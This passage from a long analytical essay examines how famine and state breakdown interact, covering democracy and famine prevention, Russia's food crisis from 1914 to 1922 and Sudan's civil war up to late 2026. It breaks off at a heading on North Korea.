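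The larger famines in Sudan and Nigeria are harder to dismiss. Sudan had an elected parliamentary government in 1988, when a famine killed about 250,000 people in the south, where the army was fighting rebels. In north-eastern Nigeria, the war with the Islamist group Boko Haram led to some 340,000 famine deaths between 2016 and 2019, under a government that had won a competitive election. Arguably, neither country was a functioning democracy, at least in the war zone. This objection has some merit, but if every democracy that has a famine is counted as not functioning, the claim that functioning democracies avoid famine could never be proved wrong.

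Plümper and Neumayer argue that a government that ignores a famine loses support among the hungry, but one that provides relief loses support among everyone else, through taxes or higher food prices. An autocrat can protect the few people who matter to the regime and leave the rest. An elected government usually needs too many votes to do that, unless the victims are a small minority, as the people of Bihar were among the Indian electorate. The theory therefore predicts that democracies have fewer famine deaths, though not zero. It also predicts that the gap widens when famine affects a larger share of the population and when more food aid is available, since aid lets a government help the victims without taking much from others. Data from 130 developing countries between 1972 and 2000 supported these predictions. Gamso (2024) similarly found, in *Food aid shocks and food insecurity*, that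 when food aid fell sharply, democratic leaders shored up food supplies and authoritarian leaders did not.

Simple counts of famines by type of government are weaker evidence than they look. The World Peace Foundation's *Democracy's Famine Prevention Record in Post-Colonial Africa* counts 22 famines: 13 in closed autocracies, 8 in autocracies that held unfree elections, one in an electoral democracy (Nigeria) and none in a liberal democracy. But its summary does not give closed autocracies' share of the continent's country-years. If that share was about 60 per cent, they would have had about 13 of the 22 famines even if the type of government made no difference. The count must also either leave out the 1988 famine in Sudan or treat Sudan's elected government as an autocracy.

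The World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* finds very few famines in countries that score above their regional average for freedom of expression. Almost all of these few occurred in collapsed or incapable states, such as Somalia and the Central African Republic, or struck a minority that the government was targeting. Sen's mechanism gives a government that could prevent famine a reason to do so. It does little where no government can act, as in Baidoa in 1992, and it is weak where most voters do not care about the people who are starving.

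### Famine as a political act

Alex de Waal, who studies famine at Tufts University, goes further than Sen, arguing that modern famines happen because people with power cause them or choose not to stop them, and that drought at most determines their timing. His *Natural Disasters and Man-made Famines* sorts 68 famines since 1870 by trigger. Armed conflict accounts for 36, climate and other natural causes for 16, government policy for 11 and genocide for 5.

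All 16 famines with natural causes struck countries with an income per head below about 1,100 dollars a year, at 2011 prices. Almost every country is now above that line, and de Waal dates the last famines set off by drought to the 1980s. But war can push a country back below the line. He puts income per head at about 650 dollars in Somalia, 350 in Yemen and 250 in South Sudan. A war can therefore leave a country less able to survive its next drought, even if the war destroys little food.

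The income line has the same weakness as the food price threshold for riots, because de Waal drew it from the cases it is meant to explain, and there are only 16 of them. Very poor countries also tend to have weak governments, so income may be standing in for state capacity. Much also depends on which cause is treated as the main one. The foundation's table puts drought first among the causes of Somalia's famine of 2011 and 2012, well after the last famine that de Waal ascribes to drought. *Historic Drivers and Triggers of Famine*, by the foundation's researchers, codes every cause of 83 famines instead of one each, and conflict, policy, climate and disease all appear at least 30 times.

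De Waal's argument about responsibility is stronger. A government that could have prevented a famine and did not is to blame, whatever the rainfall. But the rainfall may still have affected how many people died. The World Peace Foundation's *War Famines* finds that every recent great famine was connected with war or genocide, but that only about one war in ten leads to a great famine.

### Which kind of failure has killed more people?

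The table below sorts famines that began between 1900 and 2024 by the causes given in the World Peace Foundation's list.

| Main cause | Deaths | Largest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Governments or armies took food, withheld it or blocked it | 77 million | China 1958–62, Soviet Union 1931–33, China 1937–45 |
| Governments were too weak to protect farming, trade or relief | 17 million | China 1928–30, northern Russia 1918–20 |
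| Mixed or unclear | 15 million | Southern Russia and Ukraine 1921–22, Sichuan 1934–37 |

The largest entry is the Great Famine, which the foundation puts at 36 million deaths. Using the lowest estimate that Meng and colleagues cite, 16.5 million, reduces the first row to about 57 million, which is still far more than the other two rows' combined 32 million. So governments and armies that took or withheld food have killed more people than weak governments have, and no reasonable reclassification of individual famines reverses that. The first row also includes deaths caused by foreign occupiers, such as the 3.3 million Soviet prisoners of war whom Germany deliberately starved.

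The figures are much less reliable than the order. Our World in Data, which republishes the list, notes that the list's compilers consider it suitable for general conclusions but not for precise statistics. Some estimates are very uncertain. The foundation gives 330,000 deaths for North Korea in the 1990s, while Meng and colleagues repeat the common belief that two to three million died.

On the same list, famines that began after 1990 killed about 3.7 million people. Weak governments account for about 37 per cent of those deaths, compared with 16 per cent for the whole period. Many of the other deaths happened where a government or its enemies starved areas that the government did not control. If Syria, South Sudan and Yemen are counted as weak states, the share rises to about 55 per cent. The way famines are classified affects the result more for this period, because a government can be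 too weak to run a district but still able to burn its crops.

China in 1959 and Ukraine in 1932 are poor evidence about *b*, the food that a country loses when its institutions break down, because their grain collectors, police and railways were working. Somalia is a much better case, and the harm there was enormous. But a list of famines includes only the breakdowns that ended in mass death, so it will make *b* look large. The finding that about nine wars in ten do not produce a great famine partly corrects for this, but many of those wars were fought by states whose institutions held, or in countries that could still import food.

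## Did hunger and collapse feed each other in Russia, 1914 to 1922?

In Russia, food shortage helped bring down the state, and the breakdown that followed helped cause a far worse shortage. Somalia's 1992 famine, by contrast, followed a state collapse that had other causes. When the First World War began, Russia was a major grain exporter, and its government expected a glut at home once the fighting cut off foreign buyers. Within eight years the monarchy had fallen, the Bolsheviks (the communist party that seized power in October 1917) had won a civil war, and a famine had killed between three and five million people.

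### Grain that stayed in the villages

For most of this period Russia had enough grain. *Bread and Authority in Russia, 1914-1921* (Lih 1990) argues that the difficulty was getting it from the peasants to the cities and the army. Cereal output fell by about a fifth during the war, according to *Russia in the Great War* (Markevich 2019), but about a tenth of the 1913 harvest had been exported, and that share now stayed at home. On these figures, home supply fell from 90 to 80 per cent of the 1913 harvest, a loss of about 11 per cent.

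The army took about 15 million men. *Labor Misallocation and Mass Mobilization* (Castañeda Dower and Markevich, 2018) uses the draft to estimate how this affected farming. The draft rules depended on a man's family circumstances at the age of 21, usually years before the war, so the share of men conscripted varied between districts for reasons unrelated to wartime harvests. Where the army took one more worker in every hundred, the area under grain shrank by about 3 per cent. We can't simply scale that up, because the army took something like a fifth of all workers, which would imply a fall of 60 per cent, and no fall close to that size happened before 1917.

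More important for the cities, the study also found that private farms, which grew most of the grain that reached the market, cut their sowing more than farms on land held by village communes. Peasants put their remaining labour into communal plots, which guaranteed them a minimum living, and switched from wheat and barley to rye, which they ate themselves. They had little reason to sell grain, because factories were making shells instead of cloth and ploughs.

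Officials then blocked much of the trade that was left. From February 1915 military commanders could ban shipments of grain out of an area, and the army's purchasing agents used these bans to make dealers sell cheaply. Lih describes an embargo on 20 million poods (a pood is about 16 kilograms) that allowed the agents to buy 3 million for a few kopecks less per pood. In one case, dealers bought grain in Ufa for a textile city hundreds of kilometres away. After many telegrams the governor of Ufa released the grain, but the governor of Kostroma, where it was milled, kept the flour.

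The government had mostly ended the embargoes by early 1916, but it then fixed the price of grain in all sales without fixing the prices of the goods peasants bought. Farmers in Viatka province estimated that a pood of grain cost 2.12 roubles to grow, while the official price was 1.12. Purchasing agents had asked for prices by July 1916, but the government did not announce them until mid-September, and sellers held back their grain while they waited. The rivers closed to shipping a month after the announcement.

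That left the railways, which ran mainly north and south to carry exports to the Black Sea ports but now had to supply a front in the west and a swollen capital in the north-west. A shipment sent to one local council in December 1915 arrived in August 1916.

By the end of 1916 the army had no food reserves, and the agriculture minister, Aleksandr Rittikh, divided the amount it needed into quotas for each province, down to the household. He had few means of enforcing them. When a local official took ten policemen to a village in Viatka that had ignored an earlier levy of oats, he broke into the storehouses, met a furious crowd and withdrew. The governor then sent a larger force with orders to avoid bloodshed. Lih's account is good evidence that price controls and weak administration kept grain from the cities, though it cannot separate their effects exactly from each other or from those of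 the railways and the lack of goods.

### The Petrograd bread queues

Early in February 1917, snow and a shortage of fuel stopped grain trains to Petrograd. Officials cut the flour they issued to bakeries and told the city to live on its reserves. They had no rationing system, because the city council and the minister's food commissioner were quarrelling over who should run one. Flour remained in the warehouses, but customers who came late found the shops empty, and many suspected the bakers of cheating. People rushed to buy bread, which emptied the shops faster. Rittikh called the rush a panic he couldn't explain, while Lih considers it a rational way for people to protect themselves.

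On 23 February, International Women's Day, women workers went on strike over bread. (Russia's calendar was then 13 days behind the Western one.) Over the next few days the crowds went from demanding bread to demanding an end to the autocracy. On 26 February soldiers fired on the demonstrators and killed dozens. The next morning men of the Volynsky Guards regiment, some of whom had taken part in the shooting, refused to go out again and killed their officer. By evening most of the garrison had joined the revolt, and Tsar Nicholas II abdicated on 2 March.

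The link from shortage to protest is about as well documented as such a link can be. Whether protest would bring down the monarchy depended on the garrison, as it depended on the army in Ethiopia in 1974. Observers on both sides thought at the time that enough bread would have ended the movement, but the government had none to offer, so this was never tested. General Khabalov, the city's military commander, thought bread would have satisfied a crowd that asked for bread, but not one that carried banners against the autocracy.

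### From the fall of a government to the collapse of a state

The new Provisional Government declared all grain above a household's own needs to be state property and asked villages to elect committees to collect it. Peasants often removed committee members who tried to apply the law and sometimes beat or killed them. In Moscow the daily bread ration fell from about 300 grams to 100 at the start of September.

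That autumn, peasants in hungry provinces north-east of Moscow looted grain trains bound for Petrograd. Local authorities could not stop them, and some helped hand out the grain to limit the crowds' damage to the railway. Hunger and collapse fed each other here, because weak authority had left these provinces without legal supplies, and the grain that hungry people then seized did not reach the capital.

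On 16 October 1917 the food minister, Sergei Prokopovich, announced that Petrograd had grain for a week and the northern armies for little more than a day. The Bolsheviks, who had promised bread, took power nine days later. Markevich reports that in the elections that November, more townspeople voted for them in districts where conscription had damaged farming most. This supports a link between food and the Bolshevik vote, though conscription could also have turned voters against the war.

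The Bolsheviks banned private trade in grain, and in January 1919 they imposed quotas on the villages, which they called *razverstka*, the word Rittikh had used. Armed detachments collected the grain. They were supposed to take only the surplus, but Lenin later admitted that they had sometimes taken more. According to one senior official, the state gave the villages manufactured goods for about a fifth of what it took. It paid for the rest in banknotes that soon bought almost nothing.

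Peasants who expected to lose any surplus had little reason to grow one. Peasants also lacked horses, seed and tools. *American Relief and the Soviet Famine of 1921–1922* (Naumenko, Charnysh and Markevich, 2025) cites figures showing that the area under crops fell by a third between 1919 and 1921. Official statistics put the grain harvest at about 80 million tonnes in 1913, an exceptionally good year, 46 million in 1920 and 38 million in 1921.

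In the spring of 1919 an average Petrograd worker ate fewer than 1,600 calories a day (Markevich and Harrison 2011). Their paper, *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, also cites an estimate that money wages eventually fell to 4 per cent of their pre-war value. People who could leave the cities did. Petrograd's population fell from about 2.3 million early in 1917 to about 720,000 in 1920, while Moscow's fell from about two million to one million. This left the cities with fewer people to feed, but it also emptied the workshops that might have made scythes and nails to exchange for grain.

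The prices Lih reprints show how far the national market had broken up. Saratov, on the Volga, is in a region that normally sold grain to Moscow.

| Rye flour, roubles per pood | Moscow | Saratov |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Autumn 1919 | 2,400 | 600 |
| September 1920 | 26,500 | 12,000 |
| March 1921 | 120,000 | 45,000 |
| July 1921 | 161,000 | 270,000 |

Before the war, flour cost about 40 per cent more in Moscow than in Saratov. In the autumn of 1919 it cost four times as much, a gap that traders would have closed if they could have moved grain freely. Many people, known as sackmen, still carried flour to the cities on crowded trains. The state had taken over the whole job of feeding the towns, but in the spring of 1919 worker families got almost half their bread on the illegal market.

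### Revolts, drought and famine

In February 1921 the secret police counted 118 peasant revolts. The largest, led by Alexander Antonov, spread from Tambov province to its neighbours, and the rebels broke into government grain stores. Most of these peasants were rebelling against requisition, so hunger in the villages was only part of the cause.

Drought damaged the 1920 harvest and continued into 1921, when the worst-hit region had 7 millimetres of rain from April to June, compared with a normal 108. In July flour cost more in Saratov than in Moscow (last row of the table). Nearly 20 million people faced starvation across an area of roughly 1,300 by 560 kilometres.

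Estimates of the deaths range from three to five million because no usable mortality statistics exist for 1920 to 1922. Rudnytskyi and Kulyk, in *Ukraine’s Demographic Losses During the First Soviet Famine 1921–1923*, describe this as the least researched of Ukraine's three famines in the first half of the twentieth century in terms of population loss. The government added to the confusion by telling foreign relief workers that Ukraine had a surplus, but when they arrived in the winter of 1921–22, they found people starving in the south.

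Nutrition surveys help separate the effects of drought from those of requisition. In the autumn of 1920, after almost two years of quotas, adult male peasants in the provinces that later suffered drought still ate about 3,700 calories a day. By February 1922 they ate 2,200, while intake in other provinces had barely changed. Requisition had therefore not yet starved these villages before the second drought, though an autumn survey, taken soon after the harvest, would miss hunger in the spring.

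A hypothetical village shows how requisition could still have been decisive. It normally harvests 100 sacks and needs 45 for food and seed. Sowing a third less land would cut the harvest to 67 sacks, and a drought that halved the yield on all the usual land would cut it to 50, so the village could survive either one. Both together would cut it to 33, and the villagers would starve because any stores that could have covered the gap had gone to the quota.

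### What stopped the spiral

In March 1921, amid revolts across the countryside and a sailors' mutiny at the Kronstadt naval base, the government replaced the quotas with a tax in kind. The quotas had applied to whole villages, and collectors sometimes came back for more. The new tax was set for each household according to how much land it sowed and how many people it fed. Families could keep the rest, and soon they could legally sell it.

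Lih finds that the food officials resisted legal trade more than they resisted the tax. They mainly feared that free trade would destroy the little control over supplies they had built up. Many peasants also doubted the tax. According to an army report, peasants in Tambov said the decrees were good until local officials got hold of them. The reform came too late to save the 1921 harvest, and its effect on later sowings is hard to separate from the effects of peace and better weather.

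Food for the winter had to come from outside. The American Relief Administration (ARA), a private organisation headed by Herbert Hoover, agreed with the Soviet government in August 1921 to feed a million children. Congress then voted 20 million dollars for corn and seed. At its peak in July 1922 the ARA fed 10.5 million people, 4.2 million of them children, and supplied more than 70 per cent of all relief in the country.

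Naumenko and colleagues compared month-to-month changes in ARA feeding with changes in prices and diets, which removes slow-moving differences between provinces. Flour prices began to fall about three months after feeding started in a province. An 8-percentage-point increase in the share of people fed raised average food intake by 9 per cent, and the poorest peasants gained most. The price of cotton cloth did not respond, as we would expect if the food itself brought flour prices down.

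They also estimate that without the ARA the population in 1926 would have been 4.4 million smaller. That may be too high, because it rests on a single comparison across 43 provinces and includes births and migration as well as lives saved. It would also mean that the relief added about four people to the 1926 population for every ten it fed at its peak. The evidence that the relief fed people and lowered prices is much stronger.

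The American Relief Administration (ARA) had only about 200 Americans in Russia and relied on some 120,000 local staff. Its food lowered prices more in provinces with more literate and educated people. The secret police spied on it and arrested its employees, but could also help get trains moving. Because food arrived a month's supply at a time, the ARA could threaten to stop deliveries whenever officials interfered. A relief effort of this size needed ports, railways and a government able to keep most of an agreement, and by 1921 the Bolsheviks had rebuilt enough of a state to provide them.

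Some Americans believed that relief had saved the Soviet government by calming the countryside. Naumenko and colleagues found no effect of feeding on peasant unrest, though they measured unrest crudely, by counting words such as "bandits" and "discontent" in secret police reports. As in Ethiopia, the rulers survived the deadlier shortage, in this case the famine of 1921–22, which killed millions of people. Unlike the tsar in 1917, the Bolsheviks had an army that obeyed them.

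### War or Bolshevism?

Russia's collapse is hard to explain by the war alone, because other countries suffered as much. Markevich and Harrison estimate that Russia's national income was 18 per cent lower in 1917 than in 1913, while the average fall among the continental powers was 23 per cent. Germany and Austria-Hungary also had revolutions, but only as they lost the war in the autumn of 1918. Markevich comes close to blaming the war alone for 1917, arguing that Russia could not conscript 15 million men, feed them and also avoid revolution. But something about the Russian state must have made it weaker under a similar strain, and the quarrels over embargoes, prices and rationing are plausible causes.

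The opposite reading is that Bolshevik policy caused the famine. The best evidence for it comes from Markevich and Harrison, who find that output per head halved between 1917 and 1919, and that half of the total decline in large-scale industry came in 1918, before the heaviest fighting of the civil war. They conclude that confiscation and rule by decree did more damage than battle. Their data are poorest for 1918, but large factories are among the better-recorded parts of the economy, so the timing of the industrial decline is probably right.

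Lih replies that the Bolsheviks inherited an economy that was already failing. Factories had stopped making enough goods for the villages by late 1916, and political authority had broken down by the late summer of 1917. Livestock losses were worst where armies had fought, not where collectors came regularly. This convincingly explains why the cities were hungry in 1918, but it does less to excuse the quotas of 1919 to 1921, which discouraged sowing and stripped the villages of reserves just before two droughts. The provinces that had given up the most grain in 1919–20 also received more American food, which suggests greater need, though drought also hit many of these grain-growing provinces.

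The loop's strength can be roughly estimated from farm output per head, which fell by a little more than half between 1913 and 1921. If the wartime loss of a fifth was the original shock and everything after it was feedback, then 50 = 20 / (1 − ab), and the loop strength, ab, is 0.6. That figure is probably too high because the droughts came from outside the loop, although bad administration caused part of the wartime loss, which would make the true figure higher. Even at 0.5, the loop would have doubled the original loss.

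## Are hunger and breakdown feeding each other in Sudan?

Sudan's last decade broadly resembles Russia's decade after 1914. In both countries, bread protests helped bring down a long-serving ruler, the shaky government that followed fell to a coup, and a civil war then brought famine. Sudan's war, between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that grew out of militias in the western region of Darfur, began in April 2023 and was still going on in early December 2026. There is a great deal of evidence that the war causes hunger, but much less that hunger prolongs the war.

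### From lost oil to bread protests

Sudan lost 75 per cent of its oil reserves when South Sudan became independent in 2011, according to *Food, inflation, and regime stability in Africa* (Scribante, 2022). Oil had supplied more than half of the government's revenue and most of Sudan's export earnings. The government needed those export earnings to import wheat, which it sold cheaply to prevent unrest in the cities. It printed money to cover the shortfall, the currency lost value, and in 2018 the government cut the wheat subsidies. That December the price of a loaf rose from one Sudanese pound to three in some towns. On 19 December protesters in Atbara, a railway town in the north, set fire to the ruling party's offices. Within days crowds in Khartoum were calling for President Omar al-Bashir to step down.

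Scribante attributes Bashir's fall to drought and a farming slump, which led to hunger, inflation and protest. The drought is the least convincing part of this explanation because Sudan imports most of its wheat, so the price of bread in Khartoum depends mainly on the exchange rate and the subsidy. The food shock hit the cities in 2018 largely because the government had run out of dollars.

As in Petrograd, soldiers decided the outcome of the protests. Protesters began a sit-in outside army headquarters on 6 April 2019, and five days later the generals removed Bashir. That August they agreed to share power with civilians. On 25 October 2021 the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, took back full power in a coup, with the support of the RSF's commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo. The World Bank and the United States suspended aid within days. Burhan and Dagalo then quarrelled over how quickly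 the RSF should merge into the army and who would command it, and on 15 April 2023 their troops began fighting in Khartoum.

### Did food start the war?

One objection to calling Sudan an example of the loop is that the war is a contest between two armed forces for control of the state and has little to do with food. This seems mostly right about how the war began. The quarrel was about command, and no bread riot or failed harvest set it off. *Emergency and risk of Famine to persist through harvest* (2026), a detailed assessment by FEWS NET, a famine early-warning service that the US government set up, describes ethnic and tribal politics as a significant driver of the conflict. It attributes the recent defections between armed groups to opportunism, ethnic grievances and territorial ambitions, and does not mention hunger among the causes.

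The best argument that the food shock led to the war is that the bread protests removed Bashir, the one man who had kept both the army and the RSF under him. He had built up the RSF partly as insurance against his own army, and without him nobody stood above the two commanders. But the war began more than four years after the bread price rose, with a power-sharing agreement and a coup in between, and the generals could have chosen differently at each stage. Economic hardship may have raised the stakes. Arab News' *‘We eat so we don’t die’* (2026) reports that many families' salaries no longer covered their needs even before the war. Nobody has shown, though, that this made the commanders more willing to fight. The food shock of 2018 helped bring down Bashir's government, but its contribution to the collapse that followed is a guess.

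The objection is weaker for the period after the war began. A war that two armies started over command can still cause a famine, and the famine can then affect how long they fight.

### What the war does to farming

Sudan's 2025 harvest gives an unusually clean measure of how much food a country loses when its institutions break down, the quantity called *b* in the equations above. Cereal output that year was 5.2 million tonnes, 22 per cent less than in 2024, according to FAO (2026). FEWS NET calculates that it was 25 per cent below the average of the five years before the war. Rainfall was a little below normal but well spread over the season, so weather explains little of the loss. In Russia in 1921, by contrast, drought and years of requisition both reduced the harvest, which makes their effects harder to separate.

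The figure is close to the 27 per cent that Jehn and colleagues found for the average country whose worst crop shock was caused by conflict. It is rough because the government led the survey behind it but does not control most of Darfur, where the data are probably unreliable.

Fighting keeps many farmers off their land. Others can reach their fields but grow little because the organisations that used to supply them have stopped working. In 2025 the state's Agricultural Bank lent 21 per cent of what it had lent in 2022, measured in dollars. It made no loans in Darfur, Kordofan, El Gezira or the Northern state. Pumps have failed on the big irrigation schemes, looters have taken tractors, and the latest vaccination campaign reached less than a tenth of the national herd. A farmer in El Gezira said a lack of petrol had damaged large areas of maize, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Fuel Shortages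 Damage Crops in El Gezira As Food Prices Soar* (2026).

Sudan's 2025 harvest, divided evenly among about 47.5 million people, comes to 110 kilograms each, or 300 grams a day. That provides roughly 1,000 calories, before subtracting seed, animal feed and losses, while FEWS NET assumes a person needs 2,100. The FAO estimates that Sudan had to import 2.8 million tonnes in 2026, mostly wheat, and doubts that the country could pay for it all.

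### Money

Sudan's economy shrank by 37.5 per cent in 2023 and 12.8 per cent in 2024, then barely changed. By 2025 it was a little over half its pre-war size. The fighting damaged oil fields and refineries and drove out private firms. Harvests of sesame and groundnuts, both cash crops, fell to about half their pre-war level. Fewer exports mean fewer dollars, and *In Sudan's capital, food price shock puts basic staples out of reach* (Siddig, 2026) attributes much of the pound's fall to this.

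A dollar cost about 600 Sudanese pounds in March 2023 and 4,960 in June 2026. A sack of wheat that stayed at 20 dollars abroad would therefore have gone from 12,000 pounds to about 99,000. Wages have risen, but more slowly than the cost of living.

Both armies also spend money that could have bought food, fuel or fertiliser. Hassan Bashir, an economist at El Nilein University in Khartoum, told Siddig that the remaining resources often go to the war effort, including weapons and fighters' salaries. This is one economist's judgement, not backed by budget figures. War spending almost certainly leaves less money for food, fuel and fertiliser, as it did in the last years of the Ming, but nobody can say how much less.

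### Sieges and blocked aid

Lost harvests made food scarce and expensive across Sudan, but famine occurred in particular places, mostly towns and camps that armed groups had cut off. The RSF besieged El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, for well over a year before taking it in October 2025. The RSF and an allied rebel group also besieged Kadugli, the capital of South Kordofan. FEWS NET's *Sudan Food Security Outlook* attributes the famines in both towns to the sieges.

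The army broke through to the besieged town of Kadugli in early February 2026, as Africanews (2026) reported. Trade and aid picked up there and in nearby Dilling, and prices fell in February and March. Then fighting closed in again, and drones destroyed two bridges on the road between the towns. By June, Kadugli had the highest grain prices in the country, at three times the national average. This supports the view that the fighting is driving up food prices, since a poor harvest could not have made them fall and then rise within five months.

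Low food prices can also be misleading, because people may still be unable to afford food. In June, sorghum, the main staple, was cheaper in Nyala and El Geneina, in Darfur, than in markets in the calmer east. FEWS NET attributes this partly to local supply and partly to people there having too little money to buy sorghum, as in Wollo in 1973.

Aid reached 3.2 million people in May 2026, less than a fifth of those who needed it. In Um Baru and Kernoi, two districts near the border with Chad, no food or cash had arrived since March. Visa rules, rival administrations and insecurity hold up deliveries. Attackers fired on two trucks working for the World Food Programme on 2 and 3 October, killing at least one person. The Somoud Alliance, a coalition of civilian politicians, says officials harass the volunteer groups that help feed their neighbours (allAfrica, *Famine in Sudan Is a Product of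 War, Not a Natural Disaster*, 2026).

Part of the shortfall comes from outside Sudan. Across the five countries and regions where the UN's food agencies are most worried, funding for food and nutrition aid fell from 5.1 billion dollars in 2022 to 2.0 billion in 2025.

### The official count in late 2026

The IPC has classified parts of Sudan in famine three times since the war began, but none in its most recent full analysis.

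| Period | IPC finding |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Famine in Zamzam camp, near El Fasher |
| October 2024 | Famine in more of North Darfur and in parts of South Kordofan |
| September 2025 | Famine in El Fasher and Kadugli; 21.2 million people in phase 3 or worse, 375,000 of them in phase 5 |
| February–May 2026 | No area in famine; 19.5 million in phase 3 or worse, 135,000 of them in phase 5 |
| October 2026–January 2027 | Risk of famine in 13 areas of North Darfur and South Kordofan |

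Phase 3, "crisis", covers households that go short of food or sell what they need to earn a living so they can eat. A "risk of famine" means famine is a realistic possibility if things go badly, not that analysts expect it. On 27 November, the FAO and the WFP repeated the warning about the 13 areas in a release that allAfrica (2026) republished.

The improvement since 2025 is smaller than it looks, because a famine can end in the statistics when people leave the town or die. IPC's *SUDAN* (2026), the May analysis, attributes the gains in El Fasher and Kadugli largely to people moving to places where they could find more food. When the RSF took El Fasher, most of those still there fled or died.

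The figures are also out of date, and probably too low. In late November the WFP was still using 19.5 million, a figure for February to May. The list of 13 areas matches the May projection, which assumed average or better rain and a good harvest. Instead, drought spread over more than half the country, and the late September rain came too late for most cereals, UN News reported in an article on allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). Rainfall was 30 per cent below normal in Gedaref and 20 per cent below in Sennar, two states that normally grow about a quarter of the sorghum. FEWS NET, which makes its own estimates, expected at least 22 million people to need food aid through September.

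The war also makes its effects harder to measure. Surveys in two camps in Eastern Jebel Marra, in South Darfur, found 38 and 30.8 per cent of children acutely malnourished, above the famine line of 30 per cent. Death rates were high too. Neither camp is among the 13 areas, and the IPC's review committee said it had too little survey data for a full analysis. In Um Baru the malnutrition rate was 52.9 per cent in December 2025, but FEWS NET did not classify the district as in famine because the same surveys showed only moderate hunger. Nobody has been able to survey the district since.

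### Bread in Omdurman

By late 2026 drought and disrupted shipping were pushing up food prices in much of the world. Siddig reported on 3 December from Omdurman, across the Nile from central Khartoum, that staples such as bread and beans were becoming unaffordable. A woman waiting at a bakery said 1,000 pounds now bought her three loaves, down from five a year earlier, a price rise of two-thirds.

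Other reports describe a sharper jump. In early November the price of a loaf doubled in a week and most bakeries in the capital closed, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Prisstigning på brød presser sudanere under borgerkrig* (2026). Differences in loaf size, and in official prices between states, may explain some of the gap.

The shock started abroad, but the fall in the pound probably did more of the damage. Siddig converts 1,000 pounds into about eight American cents, implying about 12,500 to the dollar. If that is right, the currency had lost about 60 per cent of its value since June, and imported wheat would cost two and a half times as much in pounds even if the world price had not changed. In November, the FAO's index of world food prices was only about 4 per cent above its 2025 average, though wheat alone may have risen more. Prices in Omdurman had also been rising well before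 December. In early August, residents reported a rise of 20 to 25 per cent in a single month, according to allAfrica.

The authorities could do little about this. In October, allAfrica reported that bakers in several states had posted videos showing flour mills ignoring price controls, even after Burhan had intervened in person. That month, new crops and restrictions on moving them lowered prices in El Gezira, while families in Khartoum, the next state to the north, could not find flour. The crops were mostly not wheat, so the restrictions did not cause the flour shortage, but they kept cheaper grain out of a hungry city, as Russian commanders' embargoes had done in 1915.

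None of this shows that high bread prices weakened the state further. The government was already too weak to make the mills follow its orders, and there is no sign so far that bread protests have changed how either army behaves.

### Does hunger prolong the war?

Hunger could prolong the war by several routes, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

| Link | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| War and failing institutions cut harvests, trade and aid | Harvest estimates, market prices, nutrition surveys | Well documented |
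| Bread prices helped to bring down Bashir | Dates and demands of the protests | Documented, though the generals decided the outcome |
| Armed groups tax traffic and control the livestock trade | FEWS NET's monitoring | Documented |
| Scarcity makes those taxes more profitable | Price gaps between towns | Conjecture |
| Fighters withhold food to get recruits | Journalists' reports from one state | Reported, scale unknown |
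| Hungry men enlist for food or pay | General reasoning and other wars | Plausible, unmeasured |
| Hunger makes the war last longer | No estimate | Conjecture |

The Ming rebels kept going by recruiting hungry people. In March 2024 CNN reported that RSF fighters in El Gezira were withholding food from villagers to make men and boys enlist. This is serious evidence that the practice occurred, but not that it supplied a large share of the RSF's troops. It also describes armed coercion more than people enlisting because they were hungry. Young men have alternatives to enlisting. FEWS NET notes that many are leaving farm work for gold mining, and millions of families have fled to other parts of Sudan or abroad.

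Both sides' growing use of drones is also evidence against hunger-driven recruitment as the main thing keeping the war going. They have relied more on drones since late 2025, partly because they had lost so many men in ground fighting and morale had suffered. They would have had less reason to switch if hunger were supplying plenty of willing soldiers. FEWS NET describes a self-reinforcing dynamic involving drones and foreign support, in which each side uses more drones as it gets more of them, to make up for weak ground forces. That dynamic would continue even if everyone in Sudan had enough to eat.

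Taxes on trade are better documented, but it is unclear whether hunger raises the revenue from them. In an invented example, a checkpoint takes a tenth of the value of every load, and 100 trucks pass each week with grain worth 10,000 dollars each, so it collects 100,000 dollars a week. If a siege triples the price of grain and cuts traffic to 20 trucks a week, it collects 60,000 dollars. At triple the price, the checkpoint collects more only if more than a third of the trucks keep coming, and traffic around Kadugli may well have fallen below that. The men at the checkpoint could still gain by looting or by reselling food inside the town, but nobody has published accounts that would show it.

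Control of aid gives armed groups power over people who depend on it, and both sides have restricted where it goes. These restrictions are good evidence that commanders see food as a weapon, but they do not show that commanders would have stopped fighting sooner without it. An army can use hunger to capture a town, and a siege that succeeds, as the RSF's did in El Fasher, may even shorten the fighting there.

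Drought may soon show whether food shocks also worsen fighting between herders and farmers. Herders usually take their animals south after November, while farmers are still harvesting, and the two often clash. FEWS NET warned in June that a severe drought would dry out pastures early, send the herds south sooner and raise the risk of local fighting over grass and water. The drought had arrived by October, and herders and farmers in the region often have ties to opposite sides in the war.

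## Why do many famines leave the state standing?

Ming China and revolutionary Russia attract historians partly because famine and the ruin of a state came together there. People who study collapse pay far less attention to famines after which the same officials go on collecting the same taxes. *Enhancement of state response capability and famine mitigation* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2025) reviews some of the resulting literature, which matches severe droughts with the end of the Akkadian civilisation in Mesopotamia, the Moche in northern Peru and Tiwanaku in the Andes. Each match may be real, but cases chosen because a state collapsed can't show how often famines lead to collapse.

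Suppose, with invented figures, that we could observe 1,000 decades in the lives of various states.

| | State collapsed | State survived |
|---|---|---|
| Decade with a famine | 8 | 92 |
| Decade without a famine | 18 | 882 |

Famine quadruples the risk of collapse here, from 2 per cent to 8, but 92 famines in 100 leave the state standing. Nearly a third of the 26 collapses involved a famine, but studying only those collapses leaves out the famines that states survived.

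A fair sample would start from food shocks, chosen by size before anyone looked at what happened to the government. A sample of famines would miss the shocks that good relief kept from becoming famines. The sample would also need similar countries that had no shock, the same number of years of follow-up for each country, and separate records of fallen governments, broken institutions, collapsed states and deaths. The crop shocks that Jehn and colleagues catalogued would make a good starting list for the years since 1961, but researchers would still have to add the political outcomes.

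Old records make this question harder to answer because a government in firm control can hide a famine. China's government did so after 1959, and it survived the deadliest famine on record. Lists of famines may therefore leave out some that the state survived.

### North Korea in the 1990s

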